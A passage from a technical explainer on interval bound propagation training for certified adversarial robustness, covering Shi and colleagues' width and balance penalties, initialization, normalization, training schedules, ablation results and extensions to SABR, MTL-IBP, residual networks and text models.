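The tolerance τ lies between 0 and 1, and Shi and colleagues set it to 0.5. A layer therefore adds to the penalty only when its bounds are more than 1/τ = 2 times as wide as the input bounds. Without normalization, the IBP initialization makes the bounds at every hidden layer about twice as wide as the input bounds, so each layer starts at about this threshold.

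Suppose one layer's bounds are ten times as wide as the input's. The ratio Δ̄₀/Δ̄ᵢ is then 0.1, which is 0.4 below the tolerance τ, and dividing by τ gives 0.8. CNN-7 has six hidden layers, so if the other five are within the tolerance, the width penalty is 0.8/6, or 0.13. The table gives the same calculation for other widths, before averaging over the layers.

| Layer width ÷ input width | Layer's penalty | Reduction if the layer becomes 10% narrower |
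|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.0022 |
| 10,000 | 0.9998 | 0.00002 |

The penalty acts most strongly on layers whose bounds are just beyond the tolerance and has almost no effect on layers whose bounds have exploded. In an untrained, normalized CNN-7, the last hidden layer's bounds are tens of millions of times as wide as the input's, so that layer's term in the penalty has almost no gradient. The formula therefore suggests that the penalty first tightens the layers near the input, which also narrows the bounds in every later layer. This may also explain why, in the training curves of Shi and colleagues, the penalty fell faster in the early epochs when they used the IBP initialization.

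As long as no neuron changes state, all widths are proportional to the radius, so the ratio depends on the network, not on the current point in the ramp. At a radius of zero the ratio is 0/0, so an implementation needs a tiny positive radius during the clean warm-up.

In Shi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 timings, the penalties increased total training time by only about 9% over 160 epochs. A ramp epoch took 64.0 seconds with the penalties and 54.8 without them. The single clean epoch also took 64.0 seconds, about twice as long as an ordinary training epoch.

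### Why the width penalty needs batch normalization

Without normalization, a network can lower this penalty without changing which images it certifies. For example, if a network has no biases, multiplying its first layer's weights by 0.1 and its output layer's weights by 10 makes every hidden interval a tenth as wide but leaves the logits and their intervals unchanged. A hidden layer whose intervals were ten times as wide as the input's now matches the input's width, so its penalty falls from 0.8 to zero. The output layer can reverse the shrinkage without raising the penalty because the penalty covers only the hidden layers.

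Batch normalization cancels such shrinkage only if the penalty uses the widths that enter ReLU, after normalization. If the penalty used the widths before normalization, training could still reduce it by shrinking a layer's weights, without raising the rest of the loss.

Even then, the learned scale and shift can shrink the measured widths without tightening the bounds in later layers. Multiplying both by 0.1 in one layer makes that layer's intervals a tenth as wide, but the next layer's normalization undoes the effect on everything after it. Shi and colleagues don't discuss this. Measuring the widths after dividing by the standard deviation but before applying the learned scale would prevent the problem, and logging the learned scales would show whether this happens during training.

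Two of their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 are consistent with this need for normalization. Without normalization, plain IBP had a verified error of 69.43 ± 0.28%. The unnormalized network in the centring and scaling experiment, which evidently used the IBP initialization and both penalties, had 69.91 ± 0.31%. The initialization and penalties apparently didn't help without normalization, though this comparison can't separate their effects.

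### The balance penalty

The second penalty uses the centre c of each neuron's interval before ReLU. For each layer, it compares what the active and inactive neurons contribute to the mean and variance of these centres:

α = (sum of c over active neurons) / −(sum of c over inactive neurons)

β = (sum of (c − c̄)² over active neurons) / (sum of (c − c̄)² over inactive neurons),

where c̄ is the mean centre of the whole layer. Unstable neurons count towards c̄ but not towards the four sums. A value of 1 means that the two groups contribute equally. The penalty is

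balance penalty = (1/(τm)) · Σ [max(0, τ − min(α, 1/α)) + max(0, τ − min(β, 1/β))].

With τ at 0.5, neither α nor β is penalized when it is between 0.5 and 2. The penalty uses the smaller of each ratio and its inverse, so too much activity is penalized as much as too little.

Suppose a layer has one active neuron with centre 0.4, three inactive ones with centres −0.5, −0.7 and −0.8, and an unstable one with centre 0.1. The active centre is a fifth of the inactive centres' total magnitude, so α = 0.4/2.0 = 0.2. This is 0.3 below τ = 0.5, and dividing by τ gives a term of 0.6. The mean of all five centres is −0.3, so β = 0.49/0.45, or about 1.09, which adds nothing. If the other five layers of CNN-7 were balanced, the penalty averaged over all six would be 0.1, or 0.2 if this layer's β were also 0.2.

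If a layer has no unstable neurons, α equals 1 exactly when the mean centre is zero. Batch normalization already keeps the mean close to zero while the learned shifts are zero, so this half of the penalty mainly limits how far the shifts can lower the mean. The variance half can still penalize a layer whose mean is zero. If 10 of 100 neurons are active with centres at 0.9 and the other 90 are inactive with centres at −0.1, α is 1 but β is 9, and the layer's penalty is 0.78. Neither half measures the number of active or inactive neurons, so a layer can satisfy both with unequal numbers of each.

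Because the centres are values before ReLU, this penalty can reach dead neurons, which get no gradient from the ordinary or the certified loss. When α is too low, the penalty's gradient raises the centres of both active and inactive neurons. But Shi and colleagues apply the penalty only where a layer has both kinds, so it can't revive a layer whose neurons are all dead.

In the plots, the balance penalty stayed under control when training minimized it and tended to grow when it didn't, becoming largest in plain IBP without normalization. With CROWN-IBP, which bounds active neurons tightly from the start, adding the initialization or the penalties made no significant difference.

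### Choosing the weight

The weight follows the radius:

λ = λ₀ · (1 − radius/final radius).

Shi and colleagues set the starting weight λ₀ to 0.5 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With the 80-epoch smoothed ramp from the previous section, λ is about 0.46 after 20 ramp epochs, 0.31 after 40 and 0.15 after 60. The penalties therefore keep most of their weight while the radius is small.

The width penalty cannot exceed 1 and the balance penalty cannot exceed 2, so at λ₀ = 0.5 they add at most 1.5 to the loss. That is too little to have much effect when the certified loss is in the tens of thousands, so the penalties still depend on a gradual ramp.

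Shi and colleagues tested five starting weights on CNN-7 at 8/255, with five runs each:

| Starting weight λ₀ | Clean error (%) | Verified error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53.03 ± 0.56 | 66.44 ± 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 53.08 ± 0.62 | 66.54 ± 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 51.72 ± 0.40 | 65.58 ± 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 50.98 ± 0.33 | 65.42 ± 0.22 |
| 2.0 | 53.80 ± 0.37 | 66.91 ± 0.26 |

They conclude that the method is not very sensitive to this choice, which is true between 0.5 and 1.0, where the verified errors are within each other's spread. But over the whole range, the verified error varies by 1.5 percentage points, about as much as their complete method improves on plain IBP with full normalization (67.01%). A weight of 2.0 loses nearly all of that improvement.

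On TinyImageNet, Shi and colleagues use a lower regularization weight of 0.1, which they attribute to the smaller test radius of 1/255. Mao and colleagues use 0.2. The radius can't be the whole explanation, because MNIST and CIFAR-10 use the same weight even though the MNIST radius of 0.4 is almost 13 times the CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255. Later retuning has sometimes favoured lower weights too.

### Are inactive neurons harmful?

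The balance penalty is based on the assumption that too many inactive neurons reduce what a network can learn. Mao and colleagues tested this by measuring the share of neurons that clean images activate. They examined IBP, MTL-IBP and TAPS, which uses IBP bounds for the first part of a network and an adversarial attack for the rest. They show neuron use only in plots, so the table gives only its direction. The accuracies are averages over three random seeds.

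| MNIST radius | Method | Neuron use compared with IBP | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | IBP | – | 98.86 ± 0.06 | 98.25 ± 0.03 |
| 0.1 | TAPS | Lower | 99.20 ± 0.05 | 98.50 ± 0.04 |
| 0.1 | MTL-IBP | Lower | 99.16 ± 0.03 | 98.31 ± 0.06 |
| 0.3 | IBP | – | 98.55 ± 0.02 | 93.82 ± 0.10 |
| 0.3 | TAPS | Higher | 98.58 ± 0.03 | 93.90 ± 0.11 |
| 0.3 | MTL-IBP | Higher | 98.75 ± 0.02 | 93.82 ± 0.21 |

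At radius 0.1, both newer methods use fewer neurons than IBP and classify more clean images correctly. TAPS also certifies clearly more images, while MTL-IBP's lead in certified accuracy is no larger than the variation between seeds. At 0.3, both methods use more neurons than IBP. Mao and colleagues interpret this as the better methods keeping neurons in use when the task requires it. The averages support that only for MTL-IBP's clean accuracy, since the certified accuracies at 0.3 are too close to distinguish. On CIFAR-10, none of the certified methods used more neurons at the larger radius.

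So a higher share of inactive neurons doesn't by itself make a network worse, but the comparison doesn't show that inactivity helps, either. At radius 0.1, the tuned versions of TAPS and MTL-IBP gave the ordinary loss 30% of the weight and IBP gave it none, which could explain some of the difference in clean accuracy. Every certified network in the benchmark was also trained with the penalties of Shi and colleagues, so the results don't show what happens without them.

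Ordinary training leaves most neurons inactive too. Clean images activated 42.99% of the neurons in an ordinarily trained MNIST network and 35.79% of those in a CIFAR-10 network.

A low average share of active neurons can mean different things. If each of 100 neurons is active for a different 20% of the images, the average is 20%, and every neuron helps distinguish some images. If 20 neurons are always active and 80 are dead, the average is also 20%, but the remaining neurons act as a linear map. The concern about lost capacity applies mainly to this second case. The balance penalty doesn't distinguish between the two cases, because it sums contributions regardless of whether the same neurons are inactive for every image.

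Some networks can even lose rarely used neurons with little drop in accuracy. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) took a small, adversarially trained MNIST network and replaced each ReLU that was active on fewer than 10% of the training images with zero, and each one that was inactive on fewer than 10% with the identity. Clean accuracy fell from 98.99% to 98.94%, and the share of images that an exact verifier could certify at radius 0.1 within two minutes rose from 89.13% to 91.58%. MNIST is an easy task, and a network for CIFAR-10 may have less capacity to spare.

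### Earlier penalties and a different activation

Two years before Shi and colleagues, Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, penalized the width of every layer's bounds. They add to the IBP loss the term

Σ ‖upper bounds − lower bounds‖²,

summed over all layers, including the output. It has no tolerance and doesn't divide by the input width, so with fixed weights and neuron states it quadruples when the radius doubles. Large widths dominate it: making a layer 10% narrower always removes 19% of that layer's term, which is an enormous amount if the layer has exploded. The width penalty of Shi and colleagues is nearly flat there.

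The older penalty clearly helped training get started. On MNIST at radius 0.4, with a ramp 2.5 times as fast as the original, plain IBP failed to converge and the penalized version succeeded. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, the verified error of plain IBP stayed at 100% for more than 100 epochs, although its clean error fell to about 20%. With the penalty, the verified error declined steadily. The final results, which also include SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, are mixed:

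| Dataset and radius | Network | Clean / verified error, IBP (%) | Clean / verified error, with penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Medium | 18.88 / 100 | 49.29 / 61.81 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Large | 40.55 / 65.89 | 52.04 / 63.89 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | Small | 2.62 / 20.74 | 7.24 / 21.31 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | Medium | 1.66 / 17.50 | 1.91 / 16.53 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | Large | 1.66 / 15.01 | 1.62 / 15.58 |
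| SVHN, 8/255 | Small | 26.60 / 60.87 | 36.10 / 53.97 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | Medium | 36.58 / 55.95 | 21.55 / 54.32 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | Large | 20.00 / 52.37 | 42.62 / 59.16 |

The penalty lowers the verified error in five of the eight rows, but it raises both errors considerably on the large SVHN network. Morawiecki and colleagues suspect overfitting in their large CIFAR-10 network because they kept a long schedule designed for plain IBP.

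The CIFAR-10 errors are safer to compare within the table than with other papers, because they are low enough to suggest that the evaluation may have differed from the usual one. The smallest penalized network, with only two convolutions, reached a verified error of 60.12%, lower than the 64.16% of AD-CERT, the 2026 method with the best published result for a ReLU network at this radius. The reimplementation of plain IBP also had a lower error than the 68.44% that Gowal and colleagues reported with IBP bounds.

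Morawiecki and colleagues also found that hidden bounds were a few orders of magnitude narrower with their penalty. They list no batch normalization in their networks, so some of that narrowing could simply be due to the hidden values shrinking.

Xiao and colleagues targeted unstable neurons, for a different purpose: to speed up complete verification. For a neuron with bounds l and u before ReLU, their penalty is

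−tanh(1 + u·l).

This term approaches 1 for a neuron with wide bounds on either side of zero and −1 for one whose bounds are both far from zero on the same side. The intervals [0.5, 1.5] and [−1.5, −0.5] both give −0.94, compared with −0.24 for [−0.5, 1.5]. The product u·l equals c² − r², where c is the interval's centre and r its half-width, so minimizing the term narrows the interval and moves its centre further from zero. A neuron with a slightly negative centre therefore moves towards inactivity, which the balance penalty is meant to counteract.

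Adding a strong version of this penalty to adversarial training on MNIST cut the number of unstable neurons to 16% of its former level and made verification 65 times as fast, but lowered clean accuracy by one percentage point. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the penalty raised the share of images certified within the time limit from 7.09% to 20.27%, but lowered clean accuracy from 50.69% to 40.45% and accuracy under attack from 31.28% to 26.78%. IBP-trained networks already have few unstable neurons without the penalty, and Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which it did not improve certified training.

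Another option is to replace ReLU. Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, also observed that most neurons die during IBP training. Their activation, ParamRamp, is a parameterized ramp function. A basic ramp rises with its input and then levels off, so a neuron's output interval can have zero width at the upper level, not only at zero, where the neuron is dead.

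According to Shi and colleagues, ParamRamp reached a verified error of 67.09% with IBP and 65.08% with CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their method averaged 65.58%, with a best run of 65.03%. The ParamRamp networks trained for 3,200 epochs, compared with 160 for theirs, and Lyu and colleagues certified them with tighter linear bounds, whereas Shi and colleagues used only IBP bounds. ParamRamp also adds about 9% to the training time of IBP and 51% to that of CROWN-IBP. Unlike the penalties, it remains part of the network after the ramp, so any verifier must support it.

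## Assembling a run and adapting it to other losses and architectures

The initialization, normalization, schedules and penalties can be used together in one training run. Shi and colleagues used the configuration below for CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. By their timings, training takes about two hours and 40 minutes on a single RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2018.

| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
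| Network | CNN-7, with batch normalization after every layer except the output layer |
| Data | Random horizontal flips and random crops, normalized pixels |
| Initial weights | IBP initialization |
| Batch statistics | From the unperturbed images, applied to both ends of each interval |
| Loss | Certified loss (kappa = 0) plus the width and balance penalties |
| Penalty weight | 0.5 at radius zero, falling to 0 at the full radius; tolerance 0.5 |
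| Radius | 0 in epoch 1, smoothed ramp in epochs 2–81, 8/255 in epochs 82–160 |
| Optimizer | Adam, learning rate 0.0005 |
| Learning-rate cuts | Multiply by 0.2 at epochs 120 and 140 |
| Gradient clipping | 10 |
| Batch size | 128, or 391 updates per epoch |
| Evaluation | IBP bounds at 8/255 |
| Expected clean error | 51.72 ± 0.40% |
| Expected verified error | 65.58 ± 0.32% |

A 70-epoch version (1+20+49, with cuts at epochs 50 and 60) takes less than half the time and reached a verified error of 68.81 ± 0.24%. It can serve as a quick trial before the full run.

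### What to check in each phase

Shi and colleagues give no troubleshooting list, so the following checks come from their measurements and from the bound rules.

Before training starts, it is worth checking that the radius is in the same units as the pixels. The code divides the pixels by their standard deviation, so it must divide the radius by the same number. With a standard deviation of 0.2, a radius of 8/255 becomes 0.157. Without this division, the boxes are only a fifth of the intended size and the final verified error is too low, so any result well below AD-CERT's 64% is suspect. The fan-in used for the convolutions is also worth checking if, without normalization layers, the hidden bounds aren't about twice as wide as the input.

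By the end of the clean epoch, the clean loss should be clearly below 2.303, the loss of a constant output. If it isn't, the penalties may be the cause, since together they add up to 1.5. The certified loss is ruled out because it equals the ordinary loss at radius zero. If the clean loss still doesn't fall when the epoch is repeated with the penalty weight at zero, the fault probably lies in the data or the optimizer, not in anything specific to IBP.

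A smooth start to the ramp is only weak evidence that training will stay stable, because the radius is still below 0.7/255 after 20 of the 80 ramp epochs. The harder part comes later, when the radius grows by about 0.12/255 per epoch. The certified loss will normally rise with the radius but should stay below 2.303, the loss of a network that ignores the image. If it stays above that level, the first thing to try is a longer ramp. AD-CERT's schedule for this radius has 120 ramp epochs in a run of 240, with cuts at epochs 200 and 220. If a longer ramp isn't enough, the next option is to start kappa at 1 and lower it to 0 during the ramp. Changing the penalty weight is less promising, since the results hardly differ between 0.5 and 1.0.

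Once the radius reaches 8/255, the penalties are gone and the verified error can be compared across epochs. Checkpoints from the ramp shouldn't be considered when choosing the best one, because a smaller radius makes the task easier. If the verified error is much lower on the training images than on the test images, the first remedy to try is an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. Mao and colleagues search for the order of magnitude of its coefficient at which training and validation performance roughly match. AD-CERT uses no L1 penalty on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but a coefficient of 0.000003 at 2/255, which suggests that overfitting is mainly a concern at the smaller radius.

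In the finished network, about 21% of the neurons should be active, 76% inactive and 3% unstable. A verified error near 67% matches what Shi and colleagues measured with full normalization but without the initialization and penalties, so the first thing to check is whether the loss includes the penalties. An error near 69% matches their network without normalization, so the hidden fully connected layer may lack normalization.

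### SABR and MTL-IBP

SABR and MTL-IBP keep this framework but replace the certified loss with a less pessimistic one. SABR first runs a PGD attack to find a point in the input box where the loss is high. It then places a smaller box around that point, with radius λε for some λ between 0 and 1, and shifts it if needed to keep it inside the original box. SABR computes the training loss from IBP bounds on the smaller box.

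In the two-input network from the first section, the output should stay negative. Its exact maximum is −0.2, but the IBP bound is 0.0. The maximum occurs at x2 = 0.1, where an attack would end up. With λ = 0.2, the small box has a radius of 0.02, and its centre moves to x2 = 0.12 so that the box stays inside the original one. IBP then gives an upper bound of −0.16, much closer to the exact maximum.

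MTL-IBP instead computes two losses and mixes them:

loss = (1 − α) × adversarial loss + α × IBP loss.

In the same example, the adversarial loss would use the output −0.2 and the IBP loss the bound 0.0. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, both methods need a further adjustment. SABR shrinks the output box of every ReLU towards zero, and MTL-IBP uses a larger radius for the attack than for the IBP bounds.

The SABR and MTL-IBP losses are not guaranteed to be upper bounds on the worst-case loss. SABR's attack may miss the worst point, and MTL-IBP gives part of the weight to a loss that is usually below the worst-case loss. This doesn't affect the final certificates, which come from a verifier after training.

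Both methods keep the initialization, normalization, penalties and radius ramp of plain IBP, but the ramp now also controls the attack. Kaulen and colleagues raise the radii of the IBP bounds and the PGD attack together from zero. The width penalty should need no new tolerance for SABR's smaller boxes, because it divides each layer's width by the width of the input box.

The attack makes training slower. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* estimates that an IBP step takes as much computation as two ordinary training steps, and that a SABR or MTL-IBP step takes as much as M + 2 ordinary steps, where M is the number of attack steps. With eight attack steps, a SABR or MTL-IBP step therefore takes about five times as much computation as an IBP step.

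Monitoring also has to change, because IBP bounds may certify almost no images even for a good MTL-IBP network. A high IBP verified error at the end of such a run is therefore not a sign of failure. For AD-CERT, which has the same structure, the 2026 paper chose α using the share of unstable neurons and the IBP certification rate, as well as clean, adversarial and certified accuracy. A very high share of unstable neurons suggests too little weight on IBP, because each one adds a case for the complete verifier to split.

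Mao and colleagues use stochastic weight averaging for MTL-IBP because the training loss is no longer a reliable guide for choosing a checkpoint. This technique averages the weights from several points in the run instead of picking one.

### CROWN-IBP

For CROWN-IBP, batch normalization is the part worth copying first. Shi and colleagues found that it lowered the verified error of CNN-7 at 8/255 with the 160-epoch schedule from 68.02% to 66.93% without loss fusion, and from 76.11% to 68.8% with it. In their main comparison, the fused version with normalization averaged a slightly worse 69.67%, which is still a large improvement.

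The IBP initialization and the penalties add little to CROWN-IBP, probably because its tighter bounds already reduce the problems they address. Someone adapting the configuration can therefore leave out the penalties and focus on the schedule. Shi and colleagues found that the fused version of CROWN-IBP usually needs a longer schedule.

Tighter bounds also cause problems that none of these techniques address. Shi and colleagues cite two papers on these problems. Jovanović and colleagues trace the poor results of many tight relaxations to discontinuities in the loss and its sensitivity to changes in the weights, and Lee and colleagues point to a less smooth loss surface.

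### Residual connections, width and depth

The IBP initialization assumes that each layer feeds only the next. At a residual connection, the interval widths of a layer's input and output add. If the initialization makes them equal, the sum is twice as wide as either. Eight such connections in a row would widen the bounds by a factor of 256, regardless of fan-in.

To remove the factor, Shi and colleagues suggest dividing the weights after each residual connection by 2, which they describe as equivalent to halving the sum when later layers use it. This holds only if every path out of the sum has weights. If the next shortcut passes the sum on unchanged, halving the weights leaves that path at full width, and the bounds still grow by a factor of 1.5 per connection, which halving the sum itself would avoid.

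The doubling is mild compared with how much an ordinary layer widens the bounds. If the two clean signals are uncorrelated and equally strong, their sum is √2 times as strong, so the bounds widen by a factor of only √2 relative to the signal. A convolution with 576 inputs widens them by a factor of about 13.5 relative to the signal.

Shi and colleagues trained two residual architectures with the 160-epoch schedule they used for CNN-7. They added normalization after every convolutional and fully connected layer and removed the average pooling from Wide-ResNet because pooling worsened results with every training method they tried.

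| Architecture | Clean error (%) | Verified error (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 51.72 ± 0.40 | 65.58 ± 0.32 | 2.6 |
| Wide-ResNet | 51.95 ± 0.27 | 65.91 ± 0.14 | 5.5 |
| ResNeXt | 53.68 ± 0.33 | 66.91 ± 0.40 | 5.2 |

The recipe works on all three, but the residual networks take about twice as long to train and do no better. This helps explain why CNN-7 is still the standard network.

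Width appears to be a better use of extra computation than depth. Mao, Müller and colleagues, who introduced the tightness ratio (the width of the smallest correct box divided by that of the IBP box), recommended wider networks over deeper ones for IBP-based training. At random initialization, both make the ratio worse, but by different amounts. Extending their two-layer formula to a linear network with L layers and d neurons per layer gives roughly

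tightness ≈ (π/(2d))^((L−1)/2).

In a network with seven layers of 500 neurons, doubling the width of every layer lowers the ratio by a factor of 8, while adding one layer lowers it by a factor of about 18.

According to the summary in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, IBP training also increases tightness once the network is wide enough, so a wide network can start with looser bounds and still end up with an advantage. The calculation covers only linear networks before training, so it supports the recommendation but doesn't show how much extra width would improve accuracy.

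### Text models

*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* also reports a November 2026 test of the schedules outside image recognition. The researchers trained small recurrent and state-space models to classify film reviews. These models read a text one word at a time and update a state of fixed size. An attacker may substitute one of up to eight near-synonyms for every word. For each word, the smallest box around the numerical representations of these choices replaces the box around an image, and a scale factor that rises from 0 to 1 replaces the radius.

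Their first recipe resembled the image recipes. It had 8,000 training steps, and the first 2,000 used only the ordinary loss. The scale then followed a geometric ramp, growing by the same percentage at every step, and the certified loss ended with half of the total weight. In three of the nine runs, the model either had a clean accuracy below 60% or put more than 80% of the reviews in one class, which is close to the constant-output collapse in image networks.

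The replacement had 21,000 steps and no clean phase. Over the first 14,000 steps, the scale rose linearly, and the weight of the certified loss rose linearly to 0.8. The paper calls this weight kappa, which apparently reverses the convention used so far, where kappa would fall from 1 to 0.2. The learning rate stayed constant at 0.001, and the gradient clipping threshold fell from 1 to 0.25. The table gives averages over three seeds on 1,000 test reviews.

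| Model | First recipe, clean / certified accuracy (%) | Linear ramp, clean / certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 60.0 / 48.0 | 82.1 / 76.1 |
| minGRU-type | 66.7 / 43.5 | 84.0 / 75.7 |
| S4D-type | 58.9 / 43.0 | 81.3 / 72.4 |

None of the nine new runs collapsed. On the first two models, ordinary training reached a clean accuracy of about 88%, but its certified accuracy was zero. Training for certification therefore lowered clean accuracy by four to six percentage points.

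The new recipe was also more than two and a half times as long. The researchers chose it by comparing four schedules of 21,000 steps each, which helps separate the effect of length from that of the other changes. These figures are averages over the Mamba and minGRU-type models, measured with a single seed on reviews held out of training.

| Clean steps | Ramp | Final weight of certified loss | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
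|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,250 | Geometric, 10,500 steps | 0.5 | 84.3 | 65.7 |
| 1,750 | Linear, 14,000 steps | 0.5 | 86.6 | 72.1 |
| 0 | Linear, 14,000 steps | 0.5 | 84.7 | 72.6 |
| 0 | Linear, 14,000 steps | 0.8 | 83.6 | 75.2 |

When run for the same length, the geometric ramp did as well as the chosen recipe on clean accuracy, so the short run probably caused most of the original drop in clean accuracy. But the ramp still certified almost ten percentage points fewer reviews. Only the last two rows differ in a single setting, the final weight of the certified loss. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 increased certified accuracy by 2.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points.

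The shape of the geometric ramp may explain part of the remaining gap. It starts at a scale of 0.001, so it spends half its steps below 0.032 and then rises from 0.5 to 1 in the last tenth, or about 1,050 steps. The linear ramp takes 7,000 steps to make the same rise. The smoothed ramp for images avoids this steep final rise by growing exponentially only in its first quarter. The two text schedules also differed in their clean steps and ramp length, so this explanation remains untested.

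Recurrent models can also lower the certified loss without becoming more robust. If part of the state changes very slowly, a perturbation has little effect within a 512-word training review, but the effect accumulates over a longer text. The minGRU-type model with the linear ramp certified 75.7% of reviews on their own, 61.1% after 1,024 words of neutral text that the attacker could also alter, and 30.3% in the limit of endlessly repeated text. The researchers then limited how long the state could retain information and added a loss term covering any number of repetitions. The resulting model certified 72.2% of reviews for any number of repetitions, with 83.7% clean accuracy. On Mamba, the same changes reduced clean accuracy to below 78% in two of three seeds.

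### What the newest image methods keep

AD-CERT, published in June 2026, still uses nearly all of the 2021 configuration. The table compares the two on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Setting | Shi and colleagues | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | IBP initialization | Same |
| Normalized layers | All except the output | Same |
| Clean epochs | 1 | 1 |
| Ramp epochs | 80 | 120 |
| Total epochs | 160 | 240 |
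| Starting penalty weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Adam learning rate, clipping, batch size | 0.0005, 10, 128 | Same |
| Training loss | IBP | Half IBP, half distillation from an adversarially trained teacher |
| Weight averaging | None reported | Yes |

The schedule has changed mainly in length. The 2021 recipe was meant to shorten training, but its successor makes both the ramp and the whole run 50% longer. Kaulen and colleagues, also writing in June 2026, still use the smoothed ramp.

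AD-CERT's pseudocode raises the weight of the IBP loss along with the radius during the ramp. The final weight is 0.5 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but only 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.005 on TinyImageNet. The stabilizing devices are still needed at such small weights. If the IBP loss is 10,000, it still adds 100 to the total at a weight of 0.01, compared with about 2.3 for the ordinary loss of an untrained ten-class network.

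## What each component adds in controlled comparisons

Shi and colleagues ran an ablation, switching parts of this configuration on and off to measure what each contributes. They trained CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with eight combinations of components, each on a 70-epoch schedule (1+20+49) and a 160-epoch schedule (1+80+79). They ran every case five times and certified with IBP bounds. The table gives mean errors in percent with standard deviations.

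| Normalized layers | IBP initialization | Width penalty | Balance penalty | Verified, 70 epochs | Verified, 160 epochs | Clean, 70 epochs | Clean, 160 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No | 70.18 ± 0.18 | 69.43 ± 0.28 | 59.33 ± 0.70 | 57.08 ± 0.29 |
| Convolutions | No | No | No | 71.12 ± 0.42 | 69.21 ± 0.30 | 61.95 ± 0.80 | 57.21 ± 0.65 |
| All hidden | No | No | No | 69.88 ± 0.10 | 67.01 ± 0.29 | 58.72 ± 0.27 | 53.80 ± 0.71 |
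| All hidden | Yes | No | No | 69.60 ± 0.35 | 67.63 ± 0.34 | 58.93 ± 0.29 | 54.59 ± 0.64 |
| All hidden | Yes | Yes | No | 68.96 ± 0.49 | 66.74 ± 0.20 | 56.76 ± 0.38 | 53.08 ± 0.26 |
| All hidden | Yes | No | Yes | 69.38 ± 0.23 | 66.46 ± 0.44 | 58.49 ± 0.42 | 53.29 ± 0.76 |
| All hidden | No | Yes | Yes | 69.29 ± 0.28 | 66.34 ± 0.38 | 58.79 ± 0.40 | 52.45 ± 0.34 |
| All hidden | Yes | Yes | Yes | 68.81 ± 0.24 | 65.58 ± 0.32 | 56.64 ± 0.48 | 51.72 ± 0.40 |

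None of these 80 runs collapsed to a constant output, which has a verified error of 90%. One such run among five would have raised the standard deviation to about nine percentage points. Even the bare network trains reliably with one clean epoch and a ramp. The ablation therefore measures how much the components improve training that already works, and provides little evidence about whether they can rescue a run that would otherwise fail.

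Most standard deviations for verified error are near 0.3 points. With five runs per case, this gives the difference between two means a standard error of about 0.2 points, so random seeds alone are unlikely to produce a gap of more than about 0.5 points.

### Normalization, then everything else

At 160 epochs, the complete recipe lowers verified error by 3.85 points. Full normalization alone accounts for 2.42 points, and the initialization and penalties together account for the other 1.43. Both gains are several times the standard deviations. Normalizing only the convolutions lowers verified error by 0.22 points, which is within the spread. Clean error also falls, from 57.08% to 51.72%.

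How much each component contributes depends on which others are present. Removing the balance penalty from the complete recipe worsens the result by 1.16 points, removing the width penalty by 0.88, and removing the initialization by 0.76. Each difference exceeds the standard deviations of the two results compared. Removing normalization worsens the result by about 4.33 points, judging by the centring and scaling experiment, whose unnormalized network apparently kept the other components. These four differences add up to 7.1 points, almost twice the recipe's total gain, because the components reinforce each other.

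### The initialization needs the penalties

The initialization depends most clearly on its company. These are the verified errors of the fully normalized networks at 160 epochs:

| | Default weights (%) | IBP initialization (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 67.01 ± 0.29 | 67.63 ± 0.34 |
| Both penalties | 66.34 ± 0.38 | 65.58 ± 0.32 |

The IBP initialization raises verified error by 0.62 points without the penalties and lowers it by 0.76 points with them. Both differences exceed the standard deviations, but they nearly cancel, so the initialization has almost no effect on average. The penalties also help more with the IBP initialization, lowering verified error by 2.05 points, compared with 0.67 points with default weights.

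Shi and colleagues suggest that the initialization reduces the variance of the network's outputs, which may hurt training early in the ramp, when it is still close to ordinary training. That explanation fits these runs poorly, because normalization restores the clean signal in every hidden layer. Their explanation of the benefit, that the initialization makes the width penalty easier to minimize, is more plausible.

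The ablation never tests the initialization in the kind of network it was derived for. The difference gain describes a network without normalization, but all four rows with the IBP initialization use full normalization. The table covers eight of the 32 possible combinations of the five on/off components.

The shared settings may also favour some rows, and if they suit the complete recipe best, the table overstates its lead. Shi and colleagues used the same learning rate and gradient clipping throughout. Adam's steps are larger relative to the small weights of the IBP initialization, so a lower learning rate might have improved the row with the initialization alone. The bare network might have benefited from a positive kappa early in the ramp.

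### A longer schedule helps the full recipe most

Shi and colleagues designed the components to make short schedules work, yet the components help more on the longer one. The complete recipe lowers verified error by 1.37 points at 70 epochs and by 3.85 at 160. The same interaction appears in the benefit of the extra epochs:

| Configuration | Reduction in verified error from 70 to 160 epochs (points) |
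|---|---|
| Bare network | 0.75 |
| Convolutions normalized | 1.91 |
| All hidden layers normalized | 2.87 |
| Complete recipe | 3.23 |

Normalization accounts for most of the interaction with training length. Training for more than twice as many epochs improves the bare network only a little, but it improves the fully normalized network almost as much as it improves the complete recipe.

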